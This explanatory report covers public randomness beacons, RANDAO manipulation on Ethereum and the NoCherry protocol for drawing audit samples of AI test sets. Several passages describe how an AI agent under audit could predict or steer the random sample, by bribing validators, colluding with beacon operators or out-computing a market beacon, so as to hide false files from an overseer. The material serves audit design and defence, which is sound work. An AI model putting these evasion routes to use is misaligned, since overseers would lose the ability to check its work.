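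The hash prevented anyone from picking a coefficient directly, but the NSA could have tried a great many seeds and kept one whose curve had a weakness that only it knew about. Publishing the seed does not rule out this kind of search, which is called grinding. According to the usual, more innocent account, the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas hashed a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the wording. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the original inputs, and three times as much if the winner gave the prize to charity.

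In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) announced on 16 October that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator available on Unix computers. Someone had started it from the current time in seconds. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a seed and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. For P-256 the clock reading was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate became the published seed. Valsorda rewrote the procedure independently and confirmed the result.

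A team at Anthropic found the solution using Claude. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an internal research version of the model solved the problem in under 30 minutes. The employee who posed it had not mentioned the story about the sentence. This may have helped, since anyone who believed the story would have searched for English phrases. The team gave the prize to the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit that runs a widely used service for securing websites.

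These seeds were never secret, and the security of a curve does not depend on hiding its seed, so the discovery is no weakness in the curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) tells readers that they need to take no action. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writing for the nonprofit that received the money, considers that the answer strengthens confidence in the cryptography, and there is a calculation to support this. Two researchers had described a way to plant a hypothetical weakness by searching through about $2^{70}$ seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA had been free to choose any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had only

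$$63{,}000{,}000 \times 16 \approx 10^9 \approx 2^{30}$$

curves to choose from, about a trillion times too few. One detail is still unexplained. The procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the others are missing.

These seeds had far fewer possible values than their length suggested. A 20-byte seed can take about $10^{48}$ values, but each of these followed entirely from a public program, a clock reading and a position in the generator's output. For some 25 years, experts could not tell where the seeds had come from. Having so few possibilities did no harm to the curves, but it would ruin an audit. If an auditor's program started its generator from the time in seconds on a known day, it could draw only 86,400 different samples, however random each one looked. Colorado's 20 ten-sided dice, by contrast, allow $10^{20}$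 different seeds.

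## Public randomness beacons: NIST, drand, quantum devices and market prices

An overseer who wants a new random draw every few minutes cannot keep rolling dice and needs a machine, but the Hot Lotto fraud is a good reason not to let one person maintain it. One alternative is a randomness beacon, a shared service that the computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed in 1983. According to Bennett and Smolin's *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*, Rabin wanted it to help people make agreements at a distance, such as contracts.

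Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, names three things that an attacker must not be able to do to a beacon: predict its values, manipulate them or block them. Beacons differ in who could do each of these:

| Beacon | Who could know a value early | Who could steer it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's hardware generators | The operator, or an intruder in its system | The same | The same |
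| drand's shared key | Any 11 of 20 key holders together | Nobody, once the key exists | Any 10 of the 20 |
| A quantum device with a published proof | The operator | The operator, within limits | The operator |
| Market prices with a delay | Anyone with a much faster computer | A trader who dominates the market, or the exchange | The exchange, or a lull in trading |

### NIST: one operator and a chain of pulses

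NIST's own beacon publishes once a minute, and NIST still labels it a beta version. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, set out the design in a draft that NIST was still developing in January 2025. They call each release a pulse. The beacon makes one in four steps:

1. At least two independent hardware generators each supply 512 random bits, and the beacon hashes them together. One good generator is enough to make the result unpredictable.
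2. The beacon publishes a hash of this local value in one pulse and reveals the value itself in the next.
3. It adds the time, a serial number and the outputs of some earlier pulses, then signs everything.
4. It hashes the whole pulse, including the signature. This last hash is the output that people use as their random number.

Each pulse contains the output of the one before it, which links the pulses into a chain. If the operator changed an old pulse, its output would change too and no longer match the copy in the next pulse. Each pulse also contains the output of the first pulse of the hour, day, month and year, which gives a checker shortcuts through the chain. The first version of the beacon, which released more than two million pulses between 2013 and 2018, had no shortcuts. With the shortcuts, a checker needs fewer than 200 pulses to verify the link between any two pulses 50 years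 apart.

The chain protects past pulses from alteration, but it does not show when the operator computed them. A dishonest operator could prepare a year's pulses in January, correctly signed and linked, and give a friend a copy. To limit this, the beacon can include an outside value, such as a hash of closing share prices, lottery results or the output of a beacon in Chile. The pulse identifies a written description of the source, which should say when the value will change so that users can check that the operator followed the rule.

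If a pulse contains Tuesday's closing prices, that pulse and all later ones must have been generated after Tuesday's close. If the outside value changes daily, a dishonest operator can still generate pulses about a day ahead, which is 1,440 pulses. Including an outside value is optional, and a beacon that does not include one fills the space with zeros.

For anything shorter than that, users have to trust the operator. Kelsey and colleagues list five "promises" that outsiders generally cannot verify. For instance, the operator promises not to release a pulse before its stated time, and not to collect randomness for the next local value until the previous pulse is out. The draft also describes scenarios in which corrupted beacon software predicts or biases the output.

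Bennett and Smolin doubted that anyone would notice if a dishonest supplier hid a pseudorandom generator inside the hardware, because no practical test can tell the output of a good one from true randomness. They suggested adding the outputs of several beacons together, digit by digit. The sum is unpredictable if even one beacon is honest, provided that no operator sees the other values before choosing their own. An operator who did could pick a value that gives whatever sum they want. To prevent this, Bennett and Smolin wanted the beacons to be so far apart, and so well synchronised, that light could not carry a value from one to another in time.

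When that is impossible, they recommend using the beacons in turn. If $k$ of $n$ beacons are dishonest, a fraction $(n-k)/n$ of the digits is still unpredictable.

NIST's design avoids the problem of distance with the hash in step 2, which commits each operator to a local value a minute in advance, so that no operator can change it after seeing the others. An operator who dislikes the result can still refuse to reveal the value. RANDAO, the beacon inside the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has the same weakness.

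### drand: a signature from eleven key holders

The universities and companies in the League of Entropy jointly run a beacon called drand. Bonneau counted 20 computers running it in March 2025, of which 11 had to take part in each round. drand's undated page *Join us as a partner!* gives the number of organisations as 15. The original network publishes a value every 30 seconds. A faster one, started in August 2023, publishes every three seconds (Romailler 2023, *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*).

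Each value comes from a threshold signature, a digital signature that key holders can produce only if a set minimum number of them cooperate. The method, which drand's *Cryptography* explains, starts with a way to split a secret. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and 11 determine a curve of degree ten. Someone can hide a number as the height of a degree-ten curve at zero and give each of 20 people a different point on the curve, other than the one at zero. Any 11 of them can reconstruct the curve and find the number, but ten together learn nothing about it.

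If one person drew the curve, they would know the secret, so each drand operator draws their own. Each operator splits their own secret among all the others, then adds up the points they receive. The sums lie on a new curve, whose secret is a private key $s$ that nobody has ever seen. The operators publish the matching public key so that anyone can check the group's signatures.

In round $r$ of the fast network, the message to sign is just the round number. Operator $i$, whose share of the key is $s_i$, publishes $s_i H(r)$, where $H$ turns the number into a point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can combine 11 of these partial signatures to get

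$$\sigma_r = s\,H(r), \qquad \text{random value} = \text{Hash}(\sigma_r).$$

The result is the same whichever 11 operators take part. Unlike in ECDSA, each combination of key and round number has exactly one valid signature, so operators can't influence the result by choosing among valid signatures. Romailler mentions one exception, an attacker who swaps the group's public key for another, and advises users to write the correct key into their programs.

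The drawback is that the key $s$ fixes every future value. According to drand's *Security Model*, an attacker who controls enough nodes can compute every value the network will ever publish, but cannot change any of them. Romailler likewise describes "a complete predictability of all future rounds". This also applies to the slower network, which mixes each signature into the next round's message, because a coalition that has the key can compute the rounds one after another, much faster than the network releases them.

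Nobody else would notice, because the published values would be the same. To make such a coalition harder to assemble, drand recommends that operators regularly exchange their shares for new ones, so that a thief who has stolen five has to start again. But the new shares belong to the same key, so the exchange doesn't stop somebody who has already recovered it. Only a new key would, and Bonneau therefore advises replacing the key periodically.

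Software flaws can also undermine the threshold. In February 2025 a member of the League reported a flaw that drand's developers had introduced the previous June. McClurg (2025) explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that the flaw could have let one rogue operator recover the whole group key. The developers issued a corrected version the next day. McClurg is sure that nobody exploited the flaw on a major network, since the attack would have been "loud and immediately obvious". Reviewers had read every line of the update, which ran to about 70,000 lines, and auditors had checked its cryptography, but they all missed the flaw.

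An attacker who cannot predict drand may still be able to stop it. If ten of the 20 nodes go offline, the other ten are one short of the threshold and the network produces no new values. An audit plan should therefore specify what happens if the chosen round is late. It should also identify the draw by round number instead of clock time, as drand advises, because somebody watching the network closely may be able to assemble a value slightly before everyone else.

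Karamuk and colleagues use drand to choose which files an auditor opens. Their draw is safe from an AI developer that runs one or two of drand's nodes, but a developer that could persuade 11 node operators to help would know every sample before handing over its files.

### Quantum devices that come with evidence

A quantum beacon can provide evidence that nobody had stored its numbers in the device beforehand, which NIST's ordinary generators and drand cannot. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (Jain, Mutreja and Roberts, 2026) describes two ways to do this.

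Kavuri and colleagues demonstrated the first in 2025 with a continuously running beacon based on Bell tests. In a Bell test, two separated devices each receive a randomly chosen setting and immediately return a result. Quantum physics allows the results to be more strongly correlated than any answers the devices' makers could have arranged in advance. This reasoning holds only if the devices do not communicate during the test, so the experimenters place them too far apart for light to travel between them in time. NIST describes the assurance from such experiments as internal. The people who run the equipment can be confident in it, but users elsewhere have to trust that they set it up as they said.

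The 2026 method is meant to convince outsiders that a string is random, using a single device that nobody needs to trust. The operator runs a quantum computer and publishes a proof that anyone can check with an ordinary computer. If the proof passes, the check also produces the random string. Randomness is measured here by min-entropy. A string has $h$ bits of min-entropy if nobody can guess it with a probability better than $2^{-h}$. Earlier methods either needed a trusted random seed or guaranteed only a small fraction of a bit of min-entropy per output bit. Jain and colleagues prove that their method guarantees almost one bit per output bit without a seed. They assume that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, the idealised function from the work on salts, which here also answers quantum queries.

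They also explain that no such method can give perfect randomness, because the operator can run the device, look at the string, and discard it and try again if it is unwelcome. About 1,000 attempts are enough to get ten bits the operator wants. This hardly matters in a lottery where one ticket in a billion wins, since 1,000 attempts raise a cheat's chance only to about one in a million. An audit is much more vulnerable. If ten of 100 files are false and the audit draws five, an operator willing to help the agent would almost always find a sample with no false files within five attempts.

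The proof also doesn't show when the operator ran the device, so the operator could have known the string for weeks. In Jain and colleagues' method, the operator can tie each proof to a public label, which can include a commitment from the people using the beacon. If that label contains the fingerprints of the agent's files, the operator cannot have produced the proof before the agent finalized those files. The operator can still stop the beacon by publishing nothing or a proof that fails verification, so the method needs a separate backup.

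### Market prices and a deliberate delay

A beacon can instead take its randomness from something that many people influence and nobody is supposed to control. Researchers first studied the closing prices of shares, which provide one value per trading day. Onofri and colleagues use cryptocurrency trades, which continue day and night. Their program writes a 1 when a currency's price rises from one trade to the next, a 0 when it falls, and nothing when it stays the same. It merges the bits from 11 currencies into one string in the order of the trades.

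Such a string is less random than it looks, because one price movement can help predict the next. Onofri and colleagues estimate how much randomness each string contains, subtract three standard errors as a safety margin, and require the result to be at least 512 bits for a 256-bit output. If a string falls short, the beacon publishes a signed refusal instead of a weak value.

They tested the rule on every 2025 trade in the 11 currencies on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. None of the year's 105,120 five-minute windows failed. The median window contained 4,232 bits and the worst contained 701. With Bitcoin alone, 20.11% of the windows failed, or about 58 a day, mostly during the hours with the least trading. Lengthening the windows to 30 minutes reduced these failures to one or two in the year.

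These figures show how random the prices look to the public. A trader who placed some of the orders knows more, and no statistical test can measure how much more, because that trader's share of the string may look as random as the rest. To meet its target, the beacon would have needed at least 73% of the estimated randomness to be beyond the attacker's knowledge and control in the worst window of the year, and 12% in the median window. The scheme also relies on Binance not to tamper with its own record.

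Even a small trader could steer a simple version of this beacon that just hashed the string at the end of each window. The trader could watch the string grow, compute the output for every trade still possible in the last second, and make whichever trade gave the best result. This is called grinding, and a better hash function would not prevent it.

The remedy is to make the output slow to compute. A verifiable delay function takes a known minimum time to run, even on many machines, but its result is quick to check. One kind repeatedly squares a number in a mathematical setting with no known shortcut. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding computers doesn't speed up the calculation. The cryptocurrency Chia has used this kind since 2021, according to Bonneau. The market beacon hashes the price string into a seed, runs the delay function on it, and hashes the result to get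 the published value.

The trader can still list the possible last trades but can no longer work out where each would lead before the window closes. For this to hold, the delay has to satisfy

$$\text{delay} > A \times \text{length of the window},$$

where $A$ is how many times faster the attacker's computer is than the beacon's. If the window is five minutes and the attacker might be ten times faster, the delay must exceed 50 minutes. The beacon can still publish every five minutes by working on several windows at once, but each value appears 55 minutes after its window opened. In the worst case the attacker has it about 50 minutes before everybody else. An auditor who uses such a beacon must therefore collect the agent's files before the window closes. Waiting until just before the value appears would give a fast agent time to learn the sample and correct the files in it.

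Delay functions require computing that somebody has to pay for, and Bonneau points out that their security rests on relatively new assumptions. But Bonneau and three colleagues proved in 2025 that a jointly run beacon needs some kind of delay function to remain secure when most of its participants are dishonest.

Another difficulty arose in 2009, when the city of Takoma Park, Maryland, used financial data to audit the cryptographic proof of its election results. The independent auditor looked up the prices and got slightly different ones. Because the prices are hashed, changing one digit produces a completely different output. An auditor in this position cannot tell an innocent error in a data feed from cheating by the beacon's operator. The operator could try many plausible versions of the price history and keep the one with the most convenient output, without spending anything on trades.

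To prevent this, Onofri and colleagues propose that several reporters read the market separately and publish their strings as soon as the window closes. The beacon uses a string only if more than half of the reporters submitted that exact string. An auditor then checks that most of the strings are close to the auditor's own reading, so small errors no longer look like fraud.

### Recordings that cannot be older than a number

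A photograph of a hostage with today's newspaper can't have been taken before today. NIST's outside values work the same way, and a beacon value can show the earliest time at which any other record could have been finished. A log that contains the drand value for noon was not complete before noon, unless somebody knew the value early.

Writing the beacon's value on a recording is weak evidence of when it was made, because a forger can add the value to old footage. In 1998, Bennett and two other colleagues patented a stronger method called time-bracketed authentication. The beacon's value changes the scene itself, for example by steering a laser across it while the camera runs. Shortly afterwards, the camera sends a hash of the images to a trusted archive. The laser's path shows that the scene was filmed after the beacon published the value, and the archive's record shows that the images existed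 by the time the hash arrived.

Someone faking the recording has to wait for the value and then produce convincing images of the laser's effect before the hash is due. The method therefore depends on how long the forgery takes, and AI systems that generate realistic video have made forgery much easier than it was in 1998. A beacon that publishes every three seconds leaves a forger less time than one that publishes every minute, as long as the archive also demands its hashes quickly. The method cannot stop dishonest staff from destroying a recording or never making it. Bennett and Smolin note that the method still works when only some of the beacon's digits are unpredictable, since the forger has to respond correctly to all of them.

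### AI and the cryptography behind beacons

Beacons rely on hash functions, signatures and delay functions that nobody has proved secure. Cryptographers trust them largely because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. An AI model that was better than those experts at finding attacks could succeed. A flaw in the underlying mathematics would affect every program that relies on it, whereas the flaw that Claude found in jsrsasign was a programming error that the library's maintainer could patch.

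Breaking the cryptography would do different damage to each beacon. NIST's reference design uses the hash function SHA-512 and RSA signatures, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An attacker who could forge those signatures could pass off false pulses as real, but could not predict the next random value, which would still come from hardware. A shortcut for computing a market beacon's delay function would let traders steer the beacon again, though they still could not predict the prices. The damage would be worst for drand, which uses the elliptic curve BLS12-381. An attacker who could compute the group's private key from its public key would know every future value without corrupting any operators.

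An overseer can guard against this by adding a source of randomness that does not depend on a cryptographic key. After the agent hands over its files, the overseer rolls dice in public, waits for a drand round fixed in advance, and hashes the two results together. An agent that had broken drand's elliptic curve still could not predict the dice rolls. Because the dice are rolled before the drand value appears, whoever rolls them cannot choose a result to suit it.

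## Ethereum's RANDAO: a beacon its participants can steer

When several parties build a random value together, the last one to contribute may already know everyone else's part. That party can work out the value with and without its own contribution before deciding whether to contribute. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, has relied on a beacon with this weakness since September 2022. Researchers have calculated how much a participant could gain from the weakness and searched two years of public records for signs that anyone had exploited it.

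### How Ethereum picks its proposers

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make a 6.4-minute epoch. In each slot one participant, the proposer, may add a block of transactions to the public record and collect the rewards for it. Proposers come from a pool of more than a million validators, each backed by a deposit, or stake, of at least 32 ether. Someone with 10% of the total stake should propose about 10% of the blocks, in slots that nobody could predict.

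The beacon that makes this selection is called RANDAO. It keeps a running value of 256 bits, and each new block changes it:

1. The proposer signs the number of the current epoch with its private key and puts the signature in the block.
2. The network hashes the signature and combines the hash with the running value by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ.
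3. The running value at the end of an epoch determines all 32 proposers of the epoch after next.

A proposer cannot choose its contribution, because the epoch number is fixed and, as in drand, each key has only one valid signature for it. Only the proposer can compute the signature beforehand, but anyone can check it once it appears. However, a proposer can withhold its whole block. The slot then stays empty, the proposer loses the reward, and the running value passes to the next slot unchanged.

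### Two slots give four outcomes

Withholding helps only at the end of an epoch, because the signature of any honest proposer with a later slot will change the value in a way nobody else can predict.

Suppose one owner holds slots 31 and 32, the last two. Call the running value after slot 30 $R$, and the hashes of the owner's two signatures $a$ and $b$. The owner has both keys and can compute $a$ and $b$ at any time, so as soon as $R$ appears it can list every possible final value:

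| Slot 31 | Slot 32 | Final value | Blocks given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Publish | $R \oplus a \oplus b$ | 0 |
| Publish | Withhold | $R \oplus a$ | 1 |
| Withhold | Publish | $R \oplus b$ | 1 |
| Withhold | Withhold | $R$ | 2 |

Each value produces a different list of 32 proposers, and the owner can pick the list it prefers. Each additional slot doubles the number of choices, so someone who holds the last $k$ slots can choose among $2^k$ outcomes.

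An owner with 25% of the stake gets eight slots in an epoch on average, and ten or more about 26% of the time. If the owner can choose among four outcomes, the chance that at least one gives it ten or more is around 70%, according to Wahrstätter (2023) in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*. The blocks the owner has to give up offset some of that gain.

Any group that tosses a coin by exchanging messages has a similar problem. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no such protocol can guarantee a perfectly fair coin when half or more of the participants may be dishonest. Nobody knows the result at the start and everybody knows it at the end, so at some point one side learns something about it before the other. If that side dislikes the likely result, it can stop responding and leave the others to finish alone. Cleve showed that in a protocol with $r$ rounds, dishonest participants can shift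 the odds by at least an amount proportional to $1/r$, so extra rounds can reduce the bias but cannot remove it.

Cleve's theorem does not explain why somebody with only 10% of the stake can steer RANDAO. When most participants are honest, a beacon can avoid this bias, as drand does with threshold signatures. A delay function can prevent it even without an honest majority.

### A small gain on average

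An owner who thinks only one step ahead would pick the outcome with the most slots, less the blocks given up. But final slots are worth more than others, because they give the owner another choice later. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the best strategy for an owner who takes this into account indefinitely. It picks the outcome with the largest

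$$\text{slots received} - \text{blocks given up} + v(t),$$

where $t$ is the number of slots the owner would hold in an unbroken run at the end of the new epoch, and $v(t)$ is what that run is worth in future blocks. For an owner with 20% of the stake, $v$ is 0.90 for one final slot, 1.66 for two and 2.30 for three.

*Pseudo-MDPs* (Reynouard, 2025) gives an example in which the two ways of choosing can disagree. If an owner publishes its last block, it receives two slots, including final ones. If it withholds the block, it loses that block but receives four slots, none of them at the end. Withholding is better if the owner ignores the future, since it yields a net three against two. But if both slots gained by publishing are final ones, an owner with 20% of the stake should value them at $2 + 1.66 = 3.66$ and publish.

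Even with this strategy, the average gain is small. Alpturer and Weinberg found that an owner with 5% of the stake can propose 5.048% of the blocks, one with 10% can propose 10.19%, and one with 20% can propose 20.68%. Long runs of final slots are rare. An owner with 20% of the stake holds the last two slots in one epoch out of 25, and the last five in one out of 3,125. The owner also loses the reward for each block it withholds.

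Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025), in *Forking the RANDAO*, added a second technique. An owner with enough stake can sometimes get the network to discard another proposer's block, which removes that proposer's contribution from the running value. Programmers call this forking. The table compares the results, with the extra blocks worked out from Ethereum's 7,200 slots a day:

| Share of stake | Share of blocks, withholding only | Share of blocks, withholding and forking | Extra blocks a day with both |
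|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.048% | 5.048% | 3 |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% | 14 |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% | 69 |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% | 204 |

Forking makes almost no difference to small owners but nearly doubles the gain of an owner with 30% of the stake. It also lowers the stake needed to propose half of all blocks from 46.24% to 41.95%. Other users lose more from forking than from withholding, because the transactions in a discarded block drop out of the record. Nagy and colleagues calculated that an owner with 33% of the stake who used both techniques would reduce the network's capacity by 3.86%.

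These figures treat every block as equally valuable. In practice, a proposer can earn extra income, called maximal extractable value (MEV), by choosing and ordering the transactions in its block, for example to profit from price differences between exchanges. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) examined how this income affects the incentive to manipulate the beacon. If a slot stays empty, some of its MEV remains available to the next proposer, so an owner who also holds the next slot loses less by withholding a block. When they assumed that 40% of a block's value carries over, the best strategy for an owner with 30% of the stake earned about 5.1% more than honest behaviour, compared with 4.8% when nothing carries over.

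Rewards for long runs of blocks matter more. In another model by Alpturer and colleagues, five or more consecutive blocks earn a bonus worth ten blocks, as they might for somebody who needs several blocks in a row to manipulate a price. The owner with 30% of the stake then gains more than 10% over honest behaviour. An owner with 10% gains about 1.9% with or without the bonus. Alpturer and colleagues chose the bonus for illustration, and they note little sign that anybody systematically earns money this way on Ethereum today.

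### A large gain on one valuable slot

An owner who wants one particular slot can gain far more than these averages suggest. If each outcome gives an owner with a share $\alpha$ of the stake that slot with probability $\alpha$, then the chance that at least one of $m$ outcomes does so is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

An owner with 25% of the stake and four outcomes to choose from has a 68% chance of being able to get a particular slot. Withholding can raise the same owner's average share of blocks only from 25% to about 26%. Wahrstätter checked the effect on individual slots using real data from an epoch's last two slots. By choosing among the four possible outcomes, an owner with 25% of the stake could have secured any one of 23 slots, out of 32, two epochs later, and an owner with 10% could have secured any one of 12. One of those slots might coincide with the launch of a new token, when the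 proposer decides whose purchases go first.

An owner who knows about the valuable slot well in advance can do better still. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) examines owners who start several epochs early and use each choice partly to secure another choice in a later epoch. According to their summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a coalition with 33% of the stake could secure one chosen slot 99.5% of the time, compared with 33% without manipulation. The largest staking pool at the time, with 28% of the stake, could secure it 65% of the time, compared with 28%.

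These results come from simulations of a strategy that Tapolcai and colleagues call near-optimal, so a better one may exist. The pool with 28% would have an average of 24 outcomes to choose from, while giving up about 1.1 of its own blocks and displacing half a block of other people's. After the first few sacrifices, it could keep its full 28% share of blocks while still working towards the target.

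An audit that takes its sample from RANDAO at an announced time would be the same kind of target. In the earlier example of 100 files, ten of them false, a single random sample of five misses every false file 58% of the time. Someone who held the last two slots could choose among four samples, and at least one of them would miss every false file about 97% of the time. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes how a validator could auction its choice of outcome, so the agent under audit would not need a stake of its own.

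### Two years of records

Wahrstätter found a missed opportunity in the records for 2023. Validators belonging to Lido, a service that pools stake from many owners, held the last eight slots of one epoch, so by publishing or withholding each block they could choose among 256 outcomes. They published all eight blocks and received seven slots two epochs later. By withholding four, they could have received 16, a net 12 after subtracting the four withheld. But about 30 independent operators ran Lido's validators, and they would have had to coordinate.

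Wahrstätter also analyzed Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that controls its own validators, over one week in July 2023. Coinbase could have gained seven blocks that week by manipulating RANDAO whenever it held at least the last two slots. It expected to propose about 3,528 blocks anyway, so the gain would have been 0.2%. Coinbase would have had to weigh that against the damage to its reputation.

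If owners regularly withheld blocks to steer the beacon, the last slots of an epoch should be empty more often than the others. Alpturer and Weinberg compared all 32 slots over about 125,000 epochs and found no significant rise in missed slots at the end. Proposers missed 0.95% of their slots overall and missed the first three unusually often, probably because they had less time to react to their assignments.

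Nagy and colleagues examined the major owners individually, using records from September 2022 to October 2024. Lido's validators held the last four slots in 737 epochs and missed at least one of those slots in only three epochs. At the network's average rate, accidents alone would have caused about 28 such cases. In 12,883 other epochs, Lido published all its final blocks even though withholding some would have brought it more slots.

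They also tested whether owners received more slots than chance would predict after missing a final slot. In 80 such epochs Lido received 746 slots, compared with an expected 752 or so. Coinbase received 222 after 71 such epochs, compared with an expected 228. One extra slot each time would have raised Lido's total to about 832, well beyond what chance could plausibly explain. The test should therefore have detected habitual withholding for gain, and it found none.

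It could easily have missed a single attempt at a valuable slot. When a proposer withholds a block, nobody else can compute the missing signature, so nobody can show what the proposer gained. The proposer can also blame a network fault. Forking leaves better evidence because the discarded block's signature is already public, so anyone can calculate the alternative outcome. Nagy and colleagues found two cases in which Lido displaced another proposer's block near the end of an epoch. Lido received eight slots instead of seven each time, but two cases are too few to show intent.

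### Longer epochs, penalties and committees

Ethereum's developers could make epochs longer. The owner would then get fewer chances a day to choose an outcome, though its chance of holding the last two or three slots of any one epoch would stay the same. Alpturer and colleagues found that longer epochs reduce the average gain under every kind of reward they tried, but do not eliminate it. Longer epochs would do less to protect a single valuable slot, because an owner holding the final slots could still choose among just as many outcomes. The list of proposers would also become public further in advance. Validators now learn who will propose in a slot at most 12.8 minutes ahead, and doubling the epoch length would double that time.

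Developers could also fine proposers who miss slots late in an epoch. Alpturer and colleagues tested a fine that applies only to the last eight slots, rises with each slot and increases when an owner misses several. Missing only the final slot costs eight times as much as missing only the eighth from last, and missing all eight costs eight times as much as missing only the final one. For owners with between 5% and 10% of the stake, they calculated the fine needed to remove almost all the gain from withholding.

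Honest people would sometimes pay the fine too, because individuals who run their own validators miss roughly 1–2% of their slots by accident. The graduated fine would cost them much less than a flat fine on every missed slot, since most accidental misses are isolated and happen earlier in the epoch. But a fine large enough to cancel the average gain from manipulation might not deter an owner who expected a large profit from one slot. Some people in the Ethereum community have suggested confiscating the stake of anyone caught manipulating the beacon. Nagy and colleagues object that such a punishment would be hard to agree on and carry out in a decentralised network.

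Another proposal, *Unpredictable RANDAO* by banri, vita and Hiro, would take the random contribution away from the proposer. A committee of 16 validators would produce each slot's contribution as a threshold signature, with at least 11 of them signing. A proposer could still withhold its block, but it would have to decide without being able to compute the contributions for later slots. According to the proposal, the holder of the last $k$ slots could then foresee only $k+1$ outcomes instead of $2^k$.

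A reply to the proposal disputes this, because anyone who controls more than a third of the committee can prevent it from reaching the threshold and so may regain the choice between two outcomes in the last slot. If the network picks committee members at random in proportion to stake, an owner with a third of the stake would control the six seats needed to block a committee of 16 about 45% of the time. The same owner would control the 11 seats needed to compute a contribution alone only about 0.4% of the time. The proposal would therefore make long-range planning much harder but leave some influence over the final slot.

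banri and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off and suggest that committees of several hundred might be safer. Larger committees have more trouble creating their shared keys quickly, though, and a committee of any size adds a new way for the network to fail. If too few members sign in time, because of slow connections or because some of them refuse, the network may stop producing blocks. As a precaution, the network could keep producing blocks without new contributions and return to the original RANDAO if this lasted more than an epoch. An attacker with enough seats might then be able to force that return on purpose.

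Nagy and colleagues would prefer a beacon whose design rules out bias. They consider delay functions workable but warn that the hardware requirements are demanding. They also considered a threshold scheme that weights each validator by its stake, but the only version they knew of that suited Ethereum's signatures could not handle millions of validators.

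## AI audits whose samples are drawn after a commitment

NoCherry, an audit protocol that Karamuk and colleagues published in November 2026, uses drand to draw its samples. They ruled out RANDAO because whoever held the last slots of an epoch could steer the sample. They designed NoCherry mainly for private test sets, which are unpublished questions used to measure AI models. If the questions appear online, they can end up in a model's training data, even in reworded form, and the test then partly measures memory. If the holder keeps them secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they are any good. The holder could show a sample, but has a reason to pick the best questions.

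An outside auditor could pick the sample instead. In an earlier scheme called TRUCE, the auditor does this with its own random numbers, so nobody else can check afterwards that the choice was random. With NoCherry, anyone can check that.

### From secret questions to signed receipts

Suppose an institute holds 1,000 questions and agrees to reveal 100 of them.

1. The institute draws a secret 32-byte salt for each question and hashes it together with the question's own hash. The result is the question's fingerprint.
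2. It puts the 1,000 fingerprints in a list, adds the share it will reveal, a name for the audit and the number of the current drand round, and signs the list.
3. It sends the list to several servers with independent operators. Each server notes the arrival time and accepts the list only if the drand value two rounds after the listed one is still more than a second away.
4. When that value appears, each server hashes it together with the hash of the list, uses the result as the seed for a shuffle, and takes the first 100 questions.
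5. Each server issues a signed receipt containing the list, its arrival time, the drand value and the selected fingerprints.
6. The institute reveals the 100 questions and their salts. Anyone can then check the signatures and recompute the fingerprints and the sample, without contacting the servers. A selected question that the institute does not reveal counts as a failure.

These salts have to stay secret until the reveal, unlike password salts, which a website can store unencrypted. If they leaked early, someone who suspected that a particular question was in the test could hash it with each salt and look for a match.

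The institute writes the round number into the list because drand publishes a new value every three seconds, and the list may reach one server just before a new value and another just after. If each server used the next value, two servers could draw different samples from the same list, and the institute could choose which to show. Karamuk and colleagues tested this simpler rule with three servers. When the arrivals were 1.5 seconds apart, the servers disagreed about the round in half of the trials, and the two rounds nearly always gave different samples. With the round number in the list, servers either use the same value or refuse the submission. The team made 1,890 submissions this way, many deliberately late, and the servers accepted 807, all with the correct round.

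NoCherry depends on five assumptions:

- Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
- Nobody can forge the signatures.
- Too few of drand's operators collude to compute a value early.
- At least one of the servers whose receipts the auditor requires reports arrival times honestly, and its clock is accurate to within a second.
- The keyed hash that turns the drand value into a sample behaves like a random function.

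The assumptions about drand's operators and about the servers depend on people's honesty, while the other three depend on the difficulty of a calculation.

### How many bad items a sample finds

NoCherry can draw its sample in two ways. In batch mode it selects a fixed number of items, $m$, from the $n$ on the list. If $k$ of the items are bad, the chance of selecting at least one of them is

$$P_{\text{batch}} = 1 - \binom{n-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}.$$

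In per-item mode it decides on each item separately and selects it with probability $p$, which gives

$$P_{\text{item}} = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Karamuk and colleagues calculated these chances for batch mode:

| Items in the set | Items opened | 1 bad | 5 bad | 10 bad | 50 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 41.6% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 41.0% | 65.3% | 99.6% |
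| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

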